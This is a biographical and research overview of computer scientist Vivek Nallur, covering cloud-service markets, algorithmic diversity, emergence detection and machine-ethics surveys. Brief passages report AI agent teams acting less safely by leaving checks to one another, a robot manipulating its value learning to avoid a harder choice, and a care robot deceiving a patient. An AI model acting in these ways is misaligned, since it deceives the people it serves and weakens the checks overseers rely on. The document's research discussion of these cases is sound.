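# Vivek Nallur: from self-adaptive software to machine ethics at University College Dublin

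## Career, posts and collaborators

Vivek Nallur is a computer scientist at University College Dublin (UCD). He works on machine ethics, the study of how to build ethical behaviour into software and robots, as distinct from the ethics of their users. He came to the subject in mid-career, after working on self-adaptive systems, which are software that changes its own parts or behaviour while running to keep meeting its goals. For example, a self-adaptive business application might drop a slow cloud service and rent a faster one without a programmer stepping in.

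Nallur has used multi-agent systems in both halves of his career. In such a system, many programs each make their own decisions, and their interactions produce the overall result. Nallur and Clarke (2017), in *Clonal plasticity*, use road traffic as an example. Drivers choose between two roads without consulting each other, and how well a choice turns out depends on how many others made it. Researchers often study such systems with agent-based simulations, computer models in which many simulated individuals follow rules, and observe what results. On his academic website, Nallur calls multi-agent systems his "preferred tool". They let him give every agent the same simple rule or a complicated learning algorithm, or set different algorithms against each other. He adds that the hard part is working out afterwards which factor caused the behaviour.

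In a statement for University College Dublin's *Staff Research Interests*, Nallur wrote that he had "recently started work on Machine Ethics" and asked how to make sure that individually ethical machines do not combine to produce unethical behaviour. The statement is undated, but he spoke on the "machine ethics landscape" at the University of Helsinki in March 2019, so he had taken up the subject within about two years of arriving at UCD. That August he lectured at CERN, the particle physics laboratory in Geneva. In the abstract of that lecture, *Intelligence and Ethics in Machines*, he objects that existing attempts to give machines ethics all assume one machine dealing with one person, and asks what happens when "'real' sociality meets AI". The question fits his background, since he had spent a decade working on systems with many agents.

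### Education and industry

M. Sasikumar, whom Nallur thanks as his "first boss" in his doctoral thesis, introduced him to research. According to the biography Nallur supplied to CERN, he took a master's degree at Carnegie Mellon University in the United States, and worked for small start-ups in India and the UK and for large software companies in Palo Alto, California. The biography has no dates or company names, so the exact order of the jobs and the degree is unclear. He was working on his doctorate by 2009, when the first paper from it appeared.

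Nallur did his doctorate at the University of Birmingham under Rami Bahsoon. Xin Yao and Behzad Bordbar sat on the committee that followed his progress. His thesis, *A Decentralized Self-Adaptation Mechanism for Service-Based Applications in the Cloud* (Nallur, 2012), presents Clobmas, a marketplace where programs bid for cloud services on behalf of the applications that need them. He submitted it on 31 May 2012. Yao also co-authored the 2009 paper, and Bahsoon co-authored nearly everything else from the project, including two conference papers in 2010. Nallur and Bahsoon submitted the main journal article, which has the same title as the thesis, in March 2012, and it came out in May 2013 (Nallur and Bahsoon, 2013).

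### Trinity College Dublin and the move to UCD

From 2013 to 2016, Nallur was a post-doctoral research fellow in the Distributed Systems Group of the School of Computer Science and Statistics at Trinity College Dublin. He gives these dates in *about me* and says he was employed on Diversify, an EU project that tried to make "diversity" a founding principle in the design of adaptive systems that work together. The idea comes from ecology, where a mixed population is more likely to contain members that can cope with a shock.

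His main collaborator at Trinity was Siobhán Clarke, the founding director of Future Cities, the college's centre for smart and sustainable cities. She became a member of the Royal Irish Academy in 2023. Trinity College Dublin's *Professor Siobhan Clarke* lists a 2015 conference paper by Nallur, Amal Elgammal and Clarke on planning routes with open and crowdsourced data. Nallur and Clarke's best-developed joint work is clonal plasticity, a plant-inspired way for identical agents to make themselves different from one another.

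Nallur moved to UCD's School of Computer Science in 2017 as "lecturer/assistant professor". The clonal plasticity article went online on 7 December of that year and listed him with a Trinity affiliation and a UCD email address, which is consistent with his having done the work at Trinity and published it after moving. *Vivek Nallur*, his profile at the ADAPT Centre, an Irish research centre for digital content technology, also gives his title as assistant professor. UCD's most recent dated notice about him, from November 2025, uses only "Dr", so he may have been promoted since, but there is no sign of it.

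University College Dublin uses the term "machine ethics" more broadly than Nallur usually does. Its *Emerging Topics* includes two kinds of research under the term. The first is on harm in ordinary software, such as algorithms that deepen racial or sexual inequality. The second is on whether a programmer can make a machine ethical at all, and whether such a machine could adapt its choices to new situations or could only follow fixed rules. The school lists Nallur and Simon Caton, a machine-learning researcher, as the associated staff. Nallur's research is mostly of the second kind, and he doubts that computer scientists can do it alone. On his website he names philosophy, sociology, law and "even literature" as disciplines they need to work with. His Machine Ethics Research Group has held two interdisciplinary workshops.

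### Doctoral students

Nallur's website names four doctoral students, three of them in the Machine Ethics Research Group.

| Student | Started | Project or funder | Topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harshani Nagahamulla | 2019 | CONSUS | What-if analysis for decision support |
| Rajitha Ramanayake | 2020 | None listed | Ethical models for autonomous agents |
| Labhaoise Ní Fhaoláin | 2020 | ML-Labs | Regulation and governance of trustworthy AI |
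| Stephen Pilli | 2021 | D-REAL | Detecting cognitive biases with conversational AI |

ML-Labs is an Irish centre for doctoral training in machine learning, and D-REAL is one for digitally enhanced reality. All four students were still working on their doctorates in 2023, when Nallur wrote his entry for University College Dublin's *Supervisors & Research Topics*, a brochure for prospective postdoctoral fellows. An Irish doctorate usually takes about four years, so some or all of them have probably finished since, but neither the website nor the brochure mentions a graduation or any student who started after 2021.

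Of the four, Ramanayake has been Nallur's most regular co-author. The publication list that includes Ramanayake and Nallur (2024) contains six of their joint papers from 2021 to 2024, most of them about when a robot should bend a rule for someone's benefit. P. Wicke co-wrote one of them, a 2022 study with human participants.

Nagahamulla's research, unlike the rest of the group's, concerns farming. CONSUS (Crop Optimisation through Sensing, Understanding and Visualisation) is a partnership between UCD and Origin Enterprises, an agricultural services company, with support from Science Foundation Ireland. UCD's *CONSUS* describes a five-year project worth €17.6 million, while the university's staff pages give €14.7 million. Origin contributes crop-management research and contacts with working farms, and UCD contributes data science and agricultural science. The lead investigator is Rem Collier,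 a UCD specialist in multi-agent systems.

Within CONSUS, Nagahamulla works on decision support that can answer "what-if" and "what-if-not" questions, which researchers call counterfactual analysis. An ordinary forecasting model predicts a field's yield, while a counterfactual model has to estimate what the yield would have been with, for example, an earlier sowing date or no second round of fertiliser. This is harder because the farm's records contain only what the farmer actually did. Simple comparison with other fields can also mislead. If farmers put the most fertiliser on their poorest land, the heavily fertilised fields may have the lowest yields, and a naive model would wrongly link fertiliser to harm. A useful answer therefore needs an account of cause and effect as well as the patterns in the data.

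The problem is closer to Nallur's other interests than its subject suggests. The topics he offered to postdoctoral fellows in 2023 included "causal explanations for autonomous decisions", the detection of human biases, and the detection of unexpected behaviour in groups that mix people and AI. His two largest interdisciplinary grants are for a different kind of what-if machine, in which the user changes a rule or a plan and watches what simulated people do.

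### Simulating migrants and survivors of violence

Both grants come from COALESCE (Collaborative Alliances for Societal Challenges), an Irish public scheme that funds research across disciplines. The strand that funded the earlier project required a lead investigator from the arts, humanities or social sciences, so Nallur is the computing partner rather than the team's leader.

That project is COTHROM, short for Computing Thoughtful Rules for Migrants. (*Cothrom* is also an Irish word for fairness or balance.) Graham Finlay, of UCD's School of Politics and International Relations, leads it. UCD's *Computer Science Colleagues’ success in Interdisciplinary Research Scheme*, of January 2022, describes the award and the reasoning behind it. Policy makers cannot always foresee how a rule change will affect migrants, because migrant groups in Ireland differ greatly from each other and vary within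 themselves, so an average migrant would be a poor guide. The team therefore planned an agent-based simulation in which each simulated migrant makes decisions independently and has goals that may differ from a neighbour's. The simulation also includes chance and feedback, so that what some migrants do changes the situation of others. A user would change a rule, run the model and see how the simulated population responds. Because of chance, the same rule can give different results on different runs, so the sensible output is a range of outcomes.

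The plan concentrates on work-related visas and human rights. Nallur's entry in the 2023 brochure states the aim more directly, as computing whether existing rules, or changes to them, lead to violations of economic migrants' human rights. This is demanding because someone has to turn each right into a condition that a program can check in a simulated life. For instance, a visa that ties a worker to a single employer might count as a violation if it leaves the worker no practical way out of an abusive job, but the modeller must make a legal and moral judgement about what "practical" means before running the simulation. The simulation can then show how often the condition fails under each version of the rule, but not whether the condition was the right one.

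The project's 2023 paper, *Anxiety Among Migrants*, deals with an earlier step. It went to a workshop at AAMAS, the main international conference on multi-agent systems, where it was nominated for most visionary paper. It starts from the hypothesis, supported by some evidence, that anxiety among migrants matters enough to include in the model. It briefly reviews how other researchers have modelled emotion, then raises the questions of how to adapt their methods to agent-based modelling and whether a modeller can treat emotion separately from an agent's goals and capabilities. If the two are separable, a programmer could add an anxiety component to an existing simulated migrant without changing the rest. If they aren't, anxiety changes what the migrant tries to do. A frightened person may never apply for a permit that the rules allow, so a model without fear would overstate the permit's benefit.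 The paper doesn't settle whether emotion is separable. It is, by its own description, a prompt for discussion and reports no results, and Nallur's list of publications up to the end of 2023 has no findings from COTHROM about any actual visa rule.

Emotion is even more central to the later project, Harm2Healing. Sulagna Maitra, of UCD's Centre for Humanitarian Action, leads it, with Nallur as co-principal investigator. According to University College Dublin's *Transforming Survivor Centred GBV Response Using Human Centred AI Agents* (November 2025), it is one of 16 projects that share just over €3.5 million from that year's COALESCE round. Its users will be caseworkers who draw up care plans for survivors of gender-based violence. The team sees the gap in understanding between caseworker and survivor as the biggest obstacle to a good plan, since a plan may have cultural and social consequences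 that the caseworker doesn't anticipate. The project's simulation will show different plausible outcomes of a given plan. It will also model the survivor's emotional state, in the hope that caseworkers will understand survivors with more empathy and fit each plan better to the person. Nallur has described the goal as "survivor-choice-driven care" at a time of growing crises and cuts to aid.

These are plans announced with a grant, and no results seem to have appeared yet. Mistakes about individuals matter more here than in COTHROM, because a policy model that gets some individuals wrong may still get the population roughly right, whereas a caseworker will be looking at one survivor. A convincing but mistaken picture of that person's feelings could make the caseworker more confident and less inclined to ask. The team would need to test the simulated reactions against what survivors report,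 and collecting that evidence is slow and delicate.

Nallur also lists a smaller modelling project, COMBAT, which applied agent-based techniques to Covid-19.

### Standards and professional bodies

Outside the university, Nallur's most specific role in machine ethics is as a full voting member of the P7008 working group at the IEEE, an international engineering body that writes technical standards. He is also a Senior Member of the IEEE. P7008 is a standard for "ethically driven nudging" by robots and other autonomous systems. A nudge steers a person's choice without taking any option away. For example, a care robot might suggest an evening walk when the resident is most likely to say yes. Whether that is help or manipulation depends on whose interests it serves and what the resident would think of it. Pilli's doctoral topic is closely related, because software that can detect a person's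 cognitive biases could use them to steer that person or help to guard against them.

Nallur has also sat on the panel for ethical, legal and social questions of OpenAAL, a project on affordable technology for the care of vulnerable people. He helped organise a March 2021 symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence on implementing AI ethics. His undated profile, *Vivek Nallur*, also lists invited talks at Cambridge and Toronto and membership of the European AI Alliance, a forum connected with the expert group that advised the EU on AI.

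## Simulations of software that adapts itself

In his early research, Nallur studied how many programs can share limited resources well when nobody is in charge of them all. In his doctorate, he proposed a market for sharing cloud services. At Trinity College Dublin, he studied whether the programs would do better if they differed from one another. He tested both ideas in simulation.

### The problem of renting cloud services

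Nallur builds his thesis around an invented start-up called BizInt, which sells software for analysing a company's customers and competitors. BizInt wrote some of the software, such as the part that draws the charts. It rents the rest, including data filtering and clustering, from firms whose services run in the same cloud. Some customers want their results as fast as possible, while others care more about security and reliability. These are aspects of quality of service (QoS), meaning how well a service performs. To satisfy everyone, BizInt has to keep swapping its rented services for others that do the same work faster or more securely.

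Cloud companies made this difficult, because they sold through posted-offer markets, where the seller sets a price and the buyer can only take it or leave it. At the time, Amazon's prices for a Linux machine ran from 2 cents an hour to $2. Customers had to guess how much capacity they would need. BizInt would lose customers through poor service if it guessed too low, and pay for unused capacity if it guessed too high. Providers could lose money too, since a service nobody rents still costs money to run. Nallur represents the providers with a second invented company, SkyCompute.

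Calculating the best combination of services directly isn't practical either. An application with ten tasks and 20 possible services for each has about 10 trillion combinations, so Nallur's market, Clobmas (Cloud-based Multi-Agent System), searches for one that is good enough.

### One trade in Clobmas

In Clobmas, an "application agent" looks after BizInt's application as a whole, and a "buyer agent" shops for each task. Each type of service has its own market, where seller agents offer services and a market agent runs the auction.

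The application agent first divides the QoS targets among the buyers. Some targets are simple, such as a rule that every service must use encryption, which goes to each buyer unchanged. Numerical targets are harder because they combine in different ways. Costs add up, but reliabilities multiply, so three parallel tasks that are each 90% reliable are only about 73% reliable together. To find realistic targets, the buyers look up recent sales and report the lowest, median and highest values. The application agent then takes the first combination that meets the overall target. It divides the budget in proportion to recent prices, so the buyer of an expensive service gets more to spend.

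Each buyer then makes several bids at once. In Nallur's example, a buyer would like encryption but can do without it, accepts video at either 24 or 32 frames per second, and wants a delay of 95 milliseconds when the market median is 99. It bids for every combination of these options, using delays of 95, 97 and 99 milliseconds, which makes 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 bids. Each starts at the median market price of 80, and the buyer can't exceed its budget of 100.

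The bids go into a continuous double auction, a market in which buyers and sellers both keep revising their prices and trade whenever two offers match. Two offers match when the buyer's price is at least the seller's and the service meets every quality in the bid. The trade takes place at the price halfway between the two. Because the auction takes the first match it finds, it can miss trades. In one of Nallur's examples, it makes two trades where a full search would have found three. He accepts this because a full search becomes too slow as the number of offers grows.

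An ordinary auction of this kind would complete the sale immediately. In Clobmas the match is provisional, since a buyer with 12 bids may get several matches and needs to choose between them. Nallur's example continues with four offers:

| Offer | Price | Encryption | Frames per second | Delay (ms) | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 74 | Yes | 24 | 99 | −0.75 |
| B | 78 | Yes | 24 | 95 | 1.25 |
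| C | 80 | No | 24 | 90 | −2.75 |
| D | 76 | Yes | 32 | 92 | 2.25 |

The buyer ranks the offers using PROMETHEE, a standard method that compares each offer with the other three on every quality and adds up the advantages and disadvantages. Offer D wins, and the buyer rejects the rest. Offer C has the shortest delay but comes last because it lacks encryption. Price is only a tie-breaker here because every offer is within the budget.

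Finally, the application agent checks that the purchase keeps the whole application within its limits. If a buyer finds no match, it moves its price towards the latest sale price and tries again. Sellers also adjust their prices, but never sell below cost. Once the application is close enough to its target, its buyers leave the market. They return if a service falls short of what was promised, if the target or budget changes, or if the application has used up the calls it paid for.

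### How well the market worked

To decide what counts as "close enough", Nallur uses a utility formula:

Utility = w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + … + wₖVₖ

Each V is the value of one quality, such as speed, and each w is a weight between 0 and 1 for how much that quality matters. The "quality gap" is the difference between an application's target utility and its actual utility. In the experiments, an application counted as satisfied when the gap was within 1% in either direction, so one with better services than its target required could count as unsatisfied. The sum can also hide problems, because extra speed can make up for poor reliability unless the designer makes reliability a fixed requirement.

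Nallur wrote his own simulator, in which 300 applications adapted at the same time. Each had ten tasks, 20 candidate services per task and three qualities to consider. He averaged the results over 100 simulations.

In the auction, an average application reached its target in 18 trading rounds, compared with 140 in a posted-offer market. In both markets it then stayed satisfied for the rest of the 300 rounds, so the auction's advantage was speed.

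Across the whole market, about 85% of applications adapted successfully, compared with only 10–20% when agents bid at random. Learning from recent prices accounted for most of the improvement. The poor result for random bidding is a little surprising, since Nallur had chosen the double auction partly because of earlier research in which even random traders achieved efficient results. Those results evidently didn't carry over to a market where each buyer needs a particular mix of qualities.

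The comparison with posted offers is much less clear for the market as a whole. Nallur writes that the posted-offer market "also performs well" and is "quite similar" to the auction. He later picks 80% satisfaction as a level above what posted offers achieved, so the auction was ahead, but perhaps not by much. His claim that the auction puts more of the provider's services to use is an inference, because he measured how many applications were satisfied, not how many services SkyCompute rented out.

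Results were worse when supply and demand didn't match. When the services on offer were skewed towards certain quality levels but demand was not, satisfaction rarely passed 70% and often fell below 60%. When both supply and demand had two peaks, one for cheap services and one for high-quality ones, satisfaction mostly stayed between 60% and 70%. The market therefore often missed the 70% minimum Nallur had set for all conditions. It handled sudden change better. When every application had to return to the market at once, satisfaction dropped sharply but recovered within about 15 rounds.

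Nallur also measured how the time to reach 80% satisfaction grew with the size of the problem. He tried up to 20 tasks per application, 50 services per task, ten qualities and ten markets for each service. When he varied markets and services together, the time grew roughly in proportion to the number of each. Adding qualities increased the time most. His fitted curves give about ten and a half minutes for ten qualities and ten markets.

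Nallur concludes in the abstract that Clobmas met all its scalability goals. The goals he tested required that time grow no faster than a fourth-degree polynomial, which rules out exponential growth. But a fourth-degree polynomial can fit almost any smooth curve over a range of one to ten. The tests show that the times were manageable at these sizes, but they provide little evidence about larger ones.

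The biggest limitation is that nothing ran on a real cloud. There was no public data on what applications in commercial clouds looked like, so Nallur based his assumptions on published papers and conversations with a consultancy, Capacitas. The simulation also leaves out dishonest sellers and assumes that a third party checks whether services perform as promised. In a real market, a seller could advertise high quality, deliver something worse and return under another name. Nallur lists trust and reputation as future work. He also says that services from different companies would need to be far more standardised before an application could swap them automatically.

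### Diversity designed by hand

At Trinity, Nallur moved from studying how agents trade to studying how much they differ. If every driver's navigation app uses the same method and the same traffic data, they may all recommend the same quiet road, which then fills up. Apps that use different methods might spread the traffic out.

*Algorithm Diversity* (Nallur, O'Toole and colleagues, 2016) tested this with the Minority Game, a standard model of competition for a limited resource. In each round, 501 agents choose between two options without consulting each other. Those who pick the less popular option get one point, and the rest get nothing. At least 251 agents must lose each round, so the researchers looked at whether points evened out over 2,000 rounds.

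They used three algorithms. In BestPlay, each agent has a few fixed rules for predicting the next winning side from recent results, and follows whichever rule has the best record. The evolutionary algorithm starts with the same kind of rules, but periodically the ten worst agents replace theirs with a slightly altered mix of the rules of two of the ten best. In Roth–Erev, a form of reinforcement learning, an agent becomes more likely to repeat choices that worked, but gives old results less weight over time and sometimes tries other choices.

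The team created diversity by mixing the algorithms and varying their settings. They measured it with the Shannon index, which ecologists use for species:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of agents of type i. If all the agents are identical, H is 0. If all 501 are different, H is ln 501, or about 6.2.

The most diverse population, a mix of evolutionary and Roth–Erev agents with a diversity index of 5.13, also had the highest median score, 957 points. But a population of identical Roth–Erev agents had a median of 929. The choice of algorithm therefore mattered a great deal, and its effect is hard to separate from that of diversity because the team varied diversity by changing the proportions of the algorithms.

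The results on fairness are also mixed, and diversity doesn't guarantee an even distribution of scores. In the most diverse population, scores ranged from 774 to 1,046, a narrower range than the 666 to 1,035 for identical Roth–Erev agents. But a mix of BestPlay and Roth–Erev agents whose diversity was almost as high, at 5.03, had scores from 362 to 1,112.

### Clonal plasticity

To design diversity by hand, someone has to understand each algorithm and choose the variations, which is impractical for thousands of agents in a system that runs for years. With clonal plasticity, the agents choose the variations themselves. Nallur and Clarke introduced it with Nicolás Cardozo at a conference in May 2016 as a way for agents to adapt without central control. The 2017 article applies it to diversity.

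The idea comes from plants that reproduce by cloning, as strawberries do when they send out runners. The new plants are genetically identical to the parent but grow differently depending on the local soil and light. Similarly, a software agent replaces itself with a copy that runs the same algorithm, possibly with different settings.

Nallur and Clarke first identify the settings that can change, which they call "plasticity points". For BestPlay, these are the length of the agent's memory and the number of rules it holds. The evolutionary algorithm's plasticity point is the mutation rate, and Roth–Erev's are how quickly the agent forgets and how much it experiments.

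After a fixed number of rounds, each agent checks its own results and copies itself in one of three ways:

- If it won more than half the rounds and did better than in the previous period, it makes an exact copy.
- If it won more than half but did no better than before, it changes one setting in the same direction as last time.
- If it won less than half, it makes a larger change. In the worked example, it returns all its settings to their previous values. The article's general description is different and has the agent move another setting in a random direction.

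Unlike in a typical genetic algorithm, the agents do not need to compare themselves with the whole population. Each agent's work also grows only in proportion to the number of settings, so the method should suit large systems. The time between copies ranged from 5 to 300 rounds, depending on the algorithms.

Nallur and Clarke tested the method on the same game, again with 501 agents, 2,000 rounds and 100 repetitions. The table compares the scores with those from 2016. For clonal plasticity, it gives the range of scores across the different times between copies.

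| Algorithms | Identical agents | Least and most diverse mixes designed by hand | Clonal plasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| BestPlay | 483 | – | 490–605 |
| Evolutionary | 680 | – | 504–849 |
| Roth–Erev | 929 | – | 931–953 |
| BestPlay and evolutionary | – | 509 and 733 | 595–598 |
| BestPlay and Roth–Erev | – | 499 and 939 | 910–927 |
| Evolutionary and Roth–Erev | – | 883 and 957 | 925–938 |
| All three | – | 526 and 905 | 766–808 |

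In every mix, clonal plasticity did better than the least diverse population designed by hand and worse than the most diverse one. In the abstract, Nallur and Clarke call the method "competitive with manual diversification", which seems fair with respect to efficiency.

They also report that scores rose with diversity, from 509 at an index of 1.7 to 867 at 2.7. However, these averages combine different algorithms, and the strong Roth–Erev algorithm was also among those that produced the most diversity. The evolutionary algorithm is a cleaner test. Its diversity stayed at 2.7, but its score fell from 849 when agents copied themselves every 20 rounds to 504 when they did so every 100, so something other than the amount of diversity must explain the drop.

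The diversity figures are inconsistent. Nallur and Clarke say that hand design produced more diversity than clonal plasticity, which only reached 2.7. But they also report that the evolutionary agents ended up as 501 different types, the most possible, which should give an index of 6.2 by the formula in the article. The formula gives 2.7 with base-10 logarithms instead of natural ones. On the scale that the 2016 formula uses, clonal plasticity produced more diversity than hand design, which reached 5.13.

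The article assesses fairness with the Gini index, a measure of inequality in which zero means that everyone has the same. The index fell from 11.2 at the lowest diversity to 2.1 at the highest, with the best result, 0.9, at a diversity of 2.5. Nallur and Clarke suggest that there may be a "sweet spot" beyond which more diversity doesn't help. However, two of the values for the evolutionary algorithm are negative (−7.3 and −5.5), which is impossible for a standard Gini index when no agent has a negative score. Averaging them with positive values makes the algorithm look fairer than it was. The 2016 paper has no Gini figures, so the algorithm can't be compared directly with hand design on fairness.

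All the scores in the table are lower than the agents would get by tossing a coin. If all 501 agents did so each round, the smaller side would have about 242 agents on average, and each agent would score about 964 over the whole game, with very little inequality. Diversity seems to have helped mainly by stopping agents that learn in similar ways from crowding onto the same side. Coin tossing works this well only because the game's two options are equally good. Real roads differ in length and capacity, so a test with unequal options would give a better idea of how useful clonal plasticity is.

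Nallur and Clarke acknowledge other limits. The method works by trial and error, so it is too slow for medical devices or industrial robots that must respond quickly. It also doesn't search for the best possible solution, although an agent that happens to find one will probably keep it.

### Detecting emergent behaviour

Nallur's other main project at Trinity was on detecting emergence, which is when many independent agents together produce something none of them intended, such as a traffic jam. Emergence is hard to detect from inside the system because each agent sees only a small part of it. A driver, for example, sees only a few nearby cars.

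O'Toole (2016) addressed this problem in *Decentralised detection of emergence in complex adaptive systems*, a Trinity thesis that Clarke supervised. Nallur discussed the ideas with O'Toole during the work. In a blog post, *eamonn otoole submits his thesis on decentralized emergence detection*, Nallur highlights the questions of whether agents can detect emergence without a central observer and how they can know what to measure when both they and their surroundings keep changing.

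*Decentralised Detection of Emergence in Complex Adaptive Systems* (O'Toole, Nallur and Clarke, 2017) presents DETect, an algorithm for detecting emergence. It relies on the effect that emergence has on the agents that cause it. On an open road, for example, a driver's speed depends mostly on the driver, but in a jam it depends on the car in front. Each agent uses statistics to choose which properties of itself and its surroundings to track, and watches for a significant change in how they are related. When it finds one, it checks with other agents. If enough of them have seen a similar change at the same time, they conclude that something has emerged and send out an alert.

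Requiring agreement should reduce false alarms, since one car may slow down for many reasons. It can't remove them all, because heavy rain could change how every car drives at once. The alert doesn't indicate whether the new behaviour is harmful, so the agents or the people watching them still have to decide how to respond. O'Toole and colleagues evaluated DETect on a single simulated case study.

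## Surveys and arguments on machine ethics and regulation

Nallur brought his interest in emergence to machine ethics, asking whether machines that each behave ethically can together produce an unethical result. For example, every ambulance in a city might have software that directs it to the best nearby hospital for its patient. Each choice is right for that patient, but after a major accident the ambulances may all arrive at the same hospital and overwhelm it.

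In his CERN lecture, Nallur raised the related objection that existing methods assume one machine dealing with one person. His abstract describes most of this work as a "designer" approach, in which the programmer knows the right principles in advance. Research on language models has since supported his concern about groups. In *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), Srinivasan and colleagues found that teams of AI agents can act less safely than a single agent, largely because each agent checks less and leaves problems to the others.

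According to CERN openlab's *Artificial intelligence*, a report on the talk, Nallur also proposed developing ethics for one field at a time before attempting anything universal. Agents would repeatedly play games that represent situations in that field until they agreed on what each may and may not do. He compared this to the way human societies arrive at their norms, and it resembles the repeated games he had used to study clonal plasticity. But agreement among agents doesn't make the result ethical. Two pricing programs might settle on high prices that benefit the sellers and harm every customer, so someone has to decide whose interests count in the game.

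Nallur's group used its workshops at University College Dublin to bring in other disciplines. The 2020 workshop deliberately had no separate tracks for different disciplines, according to the university's notice, *2nd Workshop on Implementing Machine Ethics on 30th June*. The questions for discussion included whether ethics can take the form of an algorithm, who is responsible when a machine does wrong, and whether ethically capable machines have rights.

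### The 2020 survey

*Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Nallur, 2020) reviews attempts to build ethical behaviour into robots, autonomous vehicles and software. Nallur aimed for breadth and gave no search terms or rules for choosing systems. His main comparison covers ten systems from 2015 to 2019.

The systems draw on several ethical theories. Consequentialist theories judge an action by its results, while deontological ones judge it by whether it respects certain duties. Some systems use the principles of a profession, such as medical ethics. Researchers also distinguish top-down approaches, which give a machine ethical rules in advance, from bottom-up ones, which have it learn ethical behaviour from examples.

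MedEthEx, a medical adviser developed by Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen in 2006, derived general rules from cases that ethicists had already judged. If a patient refused an antibiotic that could save their life, it might advise the nurse to try again to change the patient's mind, on the grounds that someone who doesn't foresee the consequences isn't making a fully autonomous choice. The nurse could ignore the advice. Nobody tested MedEthEx with real users, but the Andersons later developed the approach into GenEth, which they used in a robot for elder care.

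Dieter Vanderelst and Alan Winfield took a top-down approach. They programmed a small humanoid robot with Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, which require a robot to protect humans, obey them and preserve itself, in that order. Every few seconds, a "consequence engine" predicted how the robot's planned action would affect the robot and people nearby. It gave the largest penalty to harming a human and the smallest to damaging the robot. If the plan scored badly, the engine interrupted it and set a new goal. Nallur calls this consequentialist, which fits how the robot chooses, although Asimov wrote the laws as duties. He also warns that the robot's ethics are "extremely fragile", because one typing error in the penalties could reverse its priorities.

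HERA, short for "hybrid ethical reasoning agents", represents an action and its consequences as a network of causes and effects, then checks whether each of several ethical principles would permit the action. A person has to draw up the network beforehand, and the robot can't revise it when circumstances change.

Nallur found serious weaknesses in the other main techniques too:

| Technique | How it works | Weakness |
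|---|---|---|
| Rule-based governor | Approves or blocks each plan according to fixed rules | Struggles with situations the designer didn't foresee |
| Constraint satisfaction | Rules out states that must never occur, such as breaches of the laws of war | Can't judge whether a use of force is proportionate |
| Model checking | Proves that a model of the machine always picks the least unethical plan | Took four days to check four properties of an autonomous aircraft |
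| Reinforcement learning | Lets the machine learn from rewards | Still needs a designer to express ethics as a reward |

Nallur concludes that researchers have not agreed on which ethical theory suits a given field or which technique suits a given theory. He suggests domain-specific ethics as an intermediate step, since people expect different things from a car and a care robot. A machine that works in several fields could give more weight to one theory in a hospital and to another on the road, as long as it was consistent within each. It would also have to explain its decisions.

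The survey partly contradicts the complaint Nallur made at CERN. He classifies four of the ten systems as allowing for several agents with different abilities or goals. However, he lists three of those four as not evaluated with users or in simulation, so his complaint still holds for five of the six systems that had been evaluated.

### Dilemmas as "whetstones"

Testing was a problem for the whole field. Only three of the ten systems had been through a user study, and four had neither a user study nor a simulation. Most researchers instead gave their machine a moral dilemma and looked at what it chose. Nallur calls these dilemmas "whetstones", meaning test cases for trying and improving a machine's ethical behaviour.

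Nallur lists four ethical dilemmas. The best known is the trolley problem, in which the driver of a runaway trolley must steer towards either five workers or one. In the burning room, a robot must decide whether to risk destruction to save an object without knowing how much its owner values it. The lying dilemma involves a healthcare robot that could use lies and guilt to get a patient to exercise. In "Cake or death", a robot that is still learning its values must choose between baking a cake and killing someone. A badly designed robot can manipulate what it learns to avoid the harder option, and end up consistently doing the wrong thing.

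Nallur accepts that the dilemmas cover few situations and may reflect the biases of the technologists who pick them. He defends their use because engineers need some benchmark and nobody had offered a better one. A benchmark normally comes with correct answers, but philosophers still argue about the trolley problem. A machine's choice can show whether the machine follows its designer's theory, which is useful for finding bugs, but not whether the theory is right. Nallur and Ramanayake later wrote more realistic dilemmas for care robots.

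### A more systematic survey

Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, surveyed much of the same field in the same year with a stricter method. They searched eight databases, which returned 706 results, and kept 37. They then followed up related work until they found nothing new that met their criteria, which brought the total to 49 papers on 48 machines. Two philosophers and a computer scientist classified the ethical theory behind each one. They couldn't agree on four papers even after several rounds, and labelled them "ambiguous". The team also asked the systems' developers to check the results. Of the 18 who replied, 12 suggested changes, mostly minor.

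This makes the survey by Tolmeijer and colleagues the better guide to what researchers had built, while Nallur's is more useful on why particular techniques fail. Both surveys treat the central question of which ethical theory to choose, and how to implement it, as unresolved. Tolmeijer and colleagues left out simulations that only explore how ethics might emerge among artificial agents, so their criteria would have excluded the research Nallur proposed at CERN.

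Both surveys are now mainly of historical interest because they predate the widespread use of large language models, whose behaviour developers shape mostly through training. A model first learns from a huge amount of text. Developers then train it further on example answers and on ratings from people or other models, often guided by a written statement of how it should behave. This approach combines top-down principles with bottom-up learning, though the result is still difficult to check. It relies heavily on reinforcement learning, which has a single entry in Nallur's table of methods.

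### The 2023 joint paper

Nallur next wrote a paper with researchers whose methods he had criticised in the survey. In *A Partially Synthesized Position on the Automation of Machine Ethics*, Nallur, Dennis and colleagues (2023) set out three positions and looked for common ground. Louise Dennis, of the University of Manchester, had worked on the aircraft study that took four days. Selmer Bringsjord and Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu, of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, build ethical reasoning out of formal logic.

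Bringsjord and Govindarajulu assume that any powerful, autonomous and intelligent machine is dangerous. As a solution, they propose that the designer choose an ethical theory and a specific code that follows from it, automate reasoning with that code, build the reasoning into the machine's operating system, and install the result in a robot. The robot then acts only on conclusions it can prove. In their notation, O(χ, a, α) means that in situation χ, agent a has an obligation to do α. If the code says that a human order creates an obligation, a checker can confirm that the obligation follows from the order, as it would check a step in a mathematical proof.

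Their example is a freight yard staffed by robots. The company chooses the doctrine of double effect, which sometimes permits harm as a side effect of preventing something worse, but never as the aim. When a runaway train is about to destroy five robots, another robot proves that it may divert the train, even though doing so will destroy one robot.

The pair also argue that machine learning alone can never automate ethics, because ethical principles are statements that someone must apply to new circumstances, and data about the past doesn't contain those circumstances. This looks less convincing now that language models, themselves products of machine learning, can state such principles and apply them to unfamiliar cases. But the logicians most want a proof that a system will behave well, and language models can't provide one.

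Dennis sees the choice of method as partly an engineering decision. Some settings need rigorous ethical reasoning behind every action, while in others a simple governor, or even machine learning, may be enough. She wants people to test whichever method they choose, since correct logic can still start from a wrong description of the world. In her example, a smart home must never intend harm. During an evacuation at night it should turn on the lights, but lights use electricity. If its designers have classed using electricity as a harm and haven't marked it as unintended, the home will leave the lights off.

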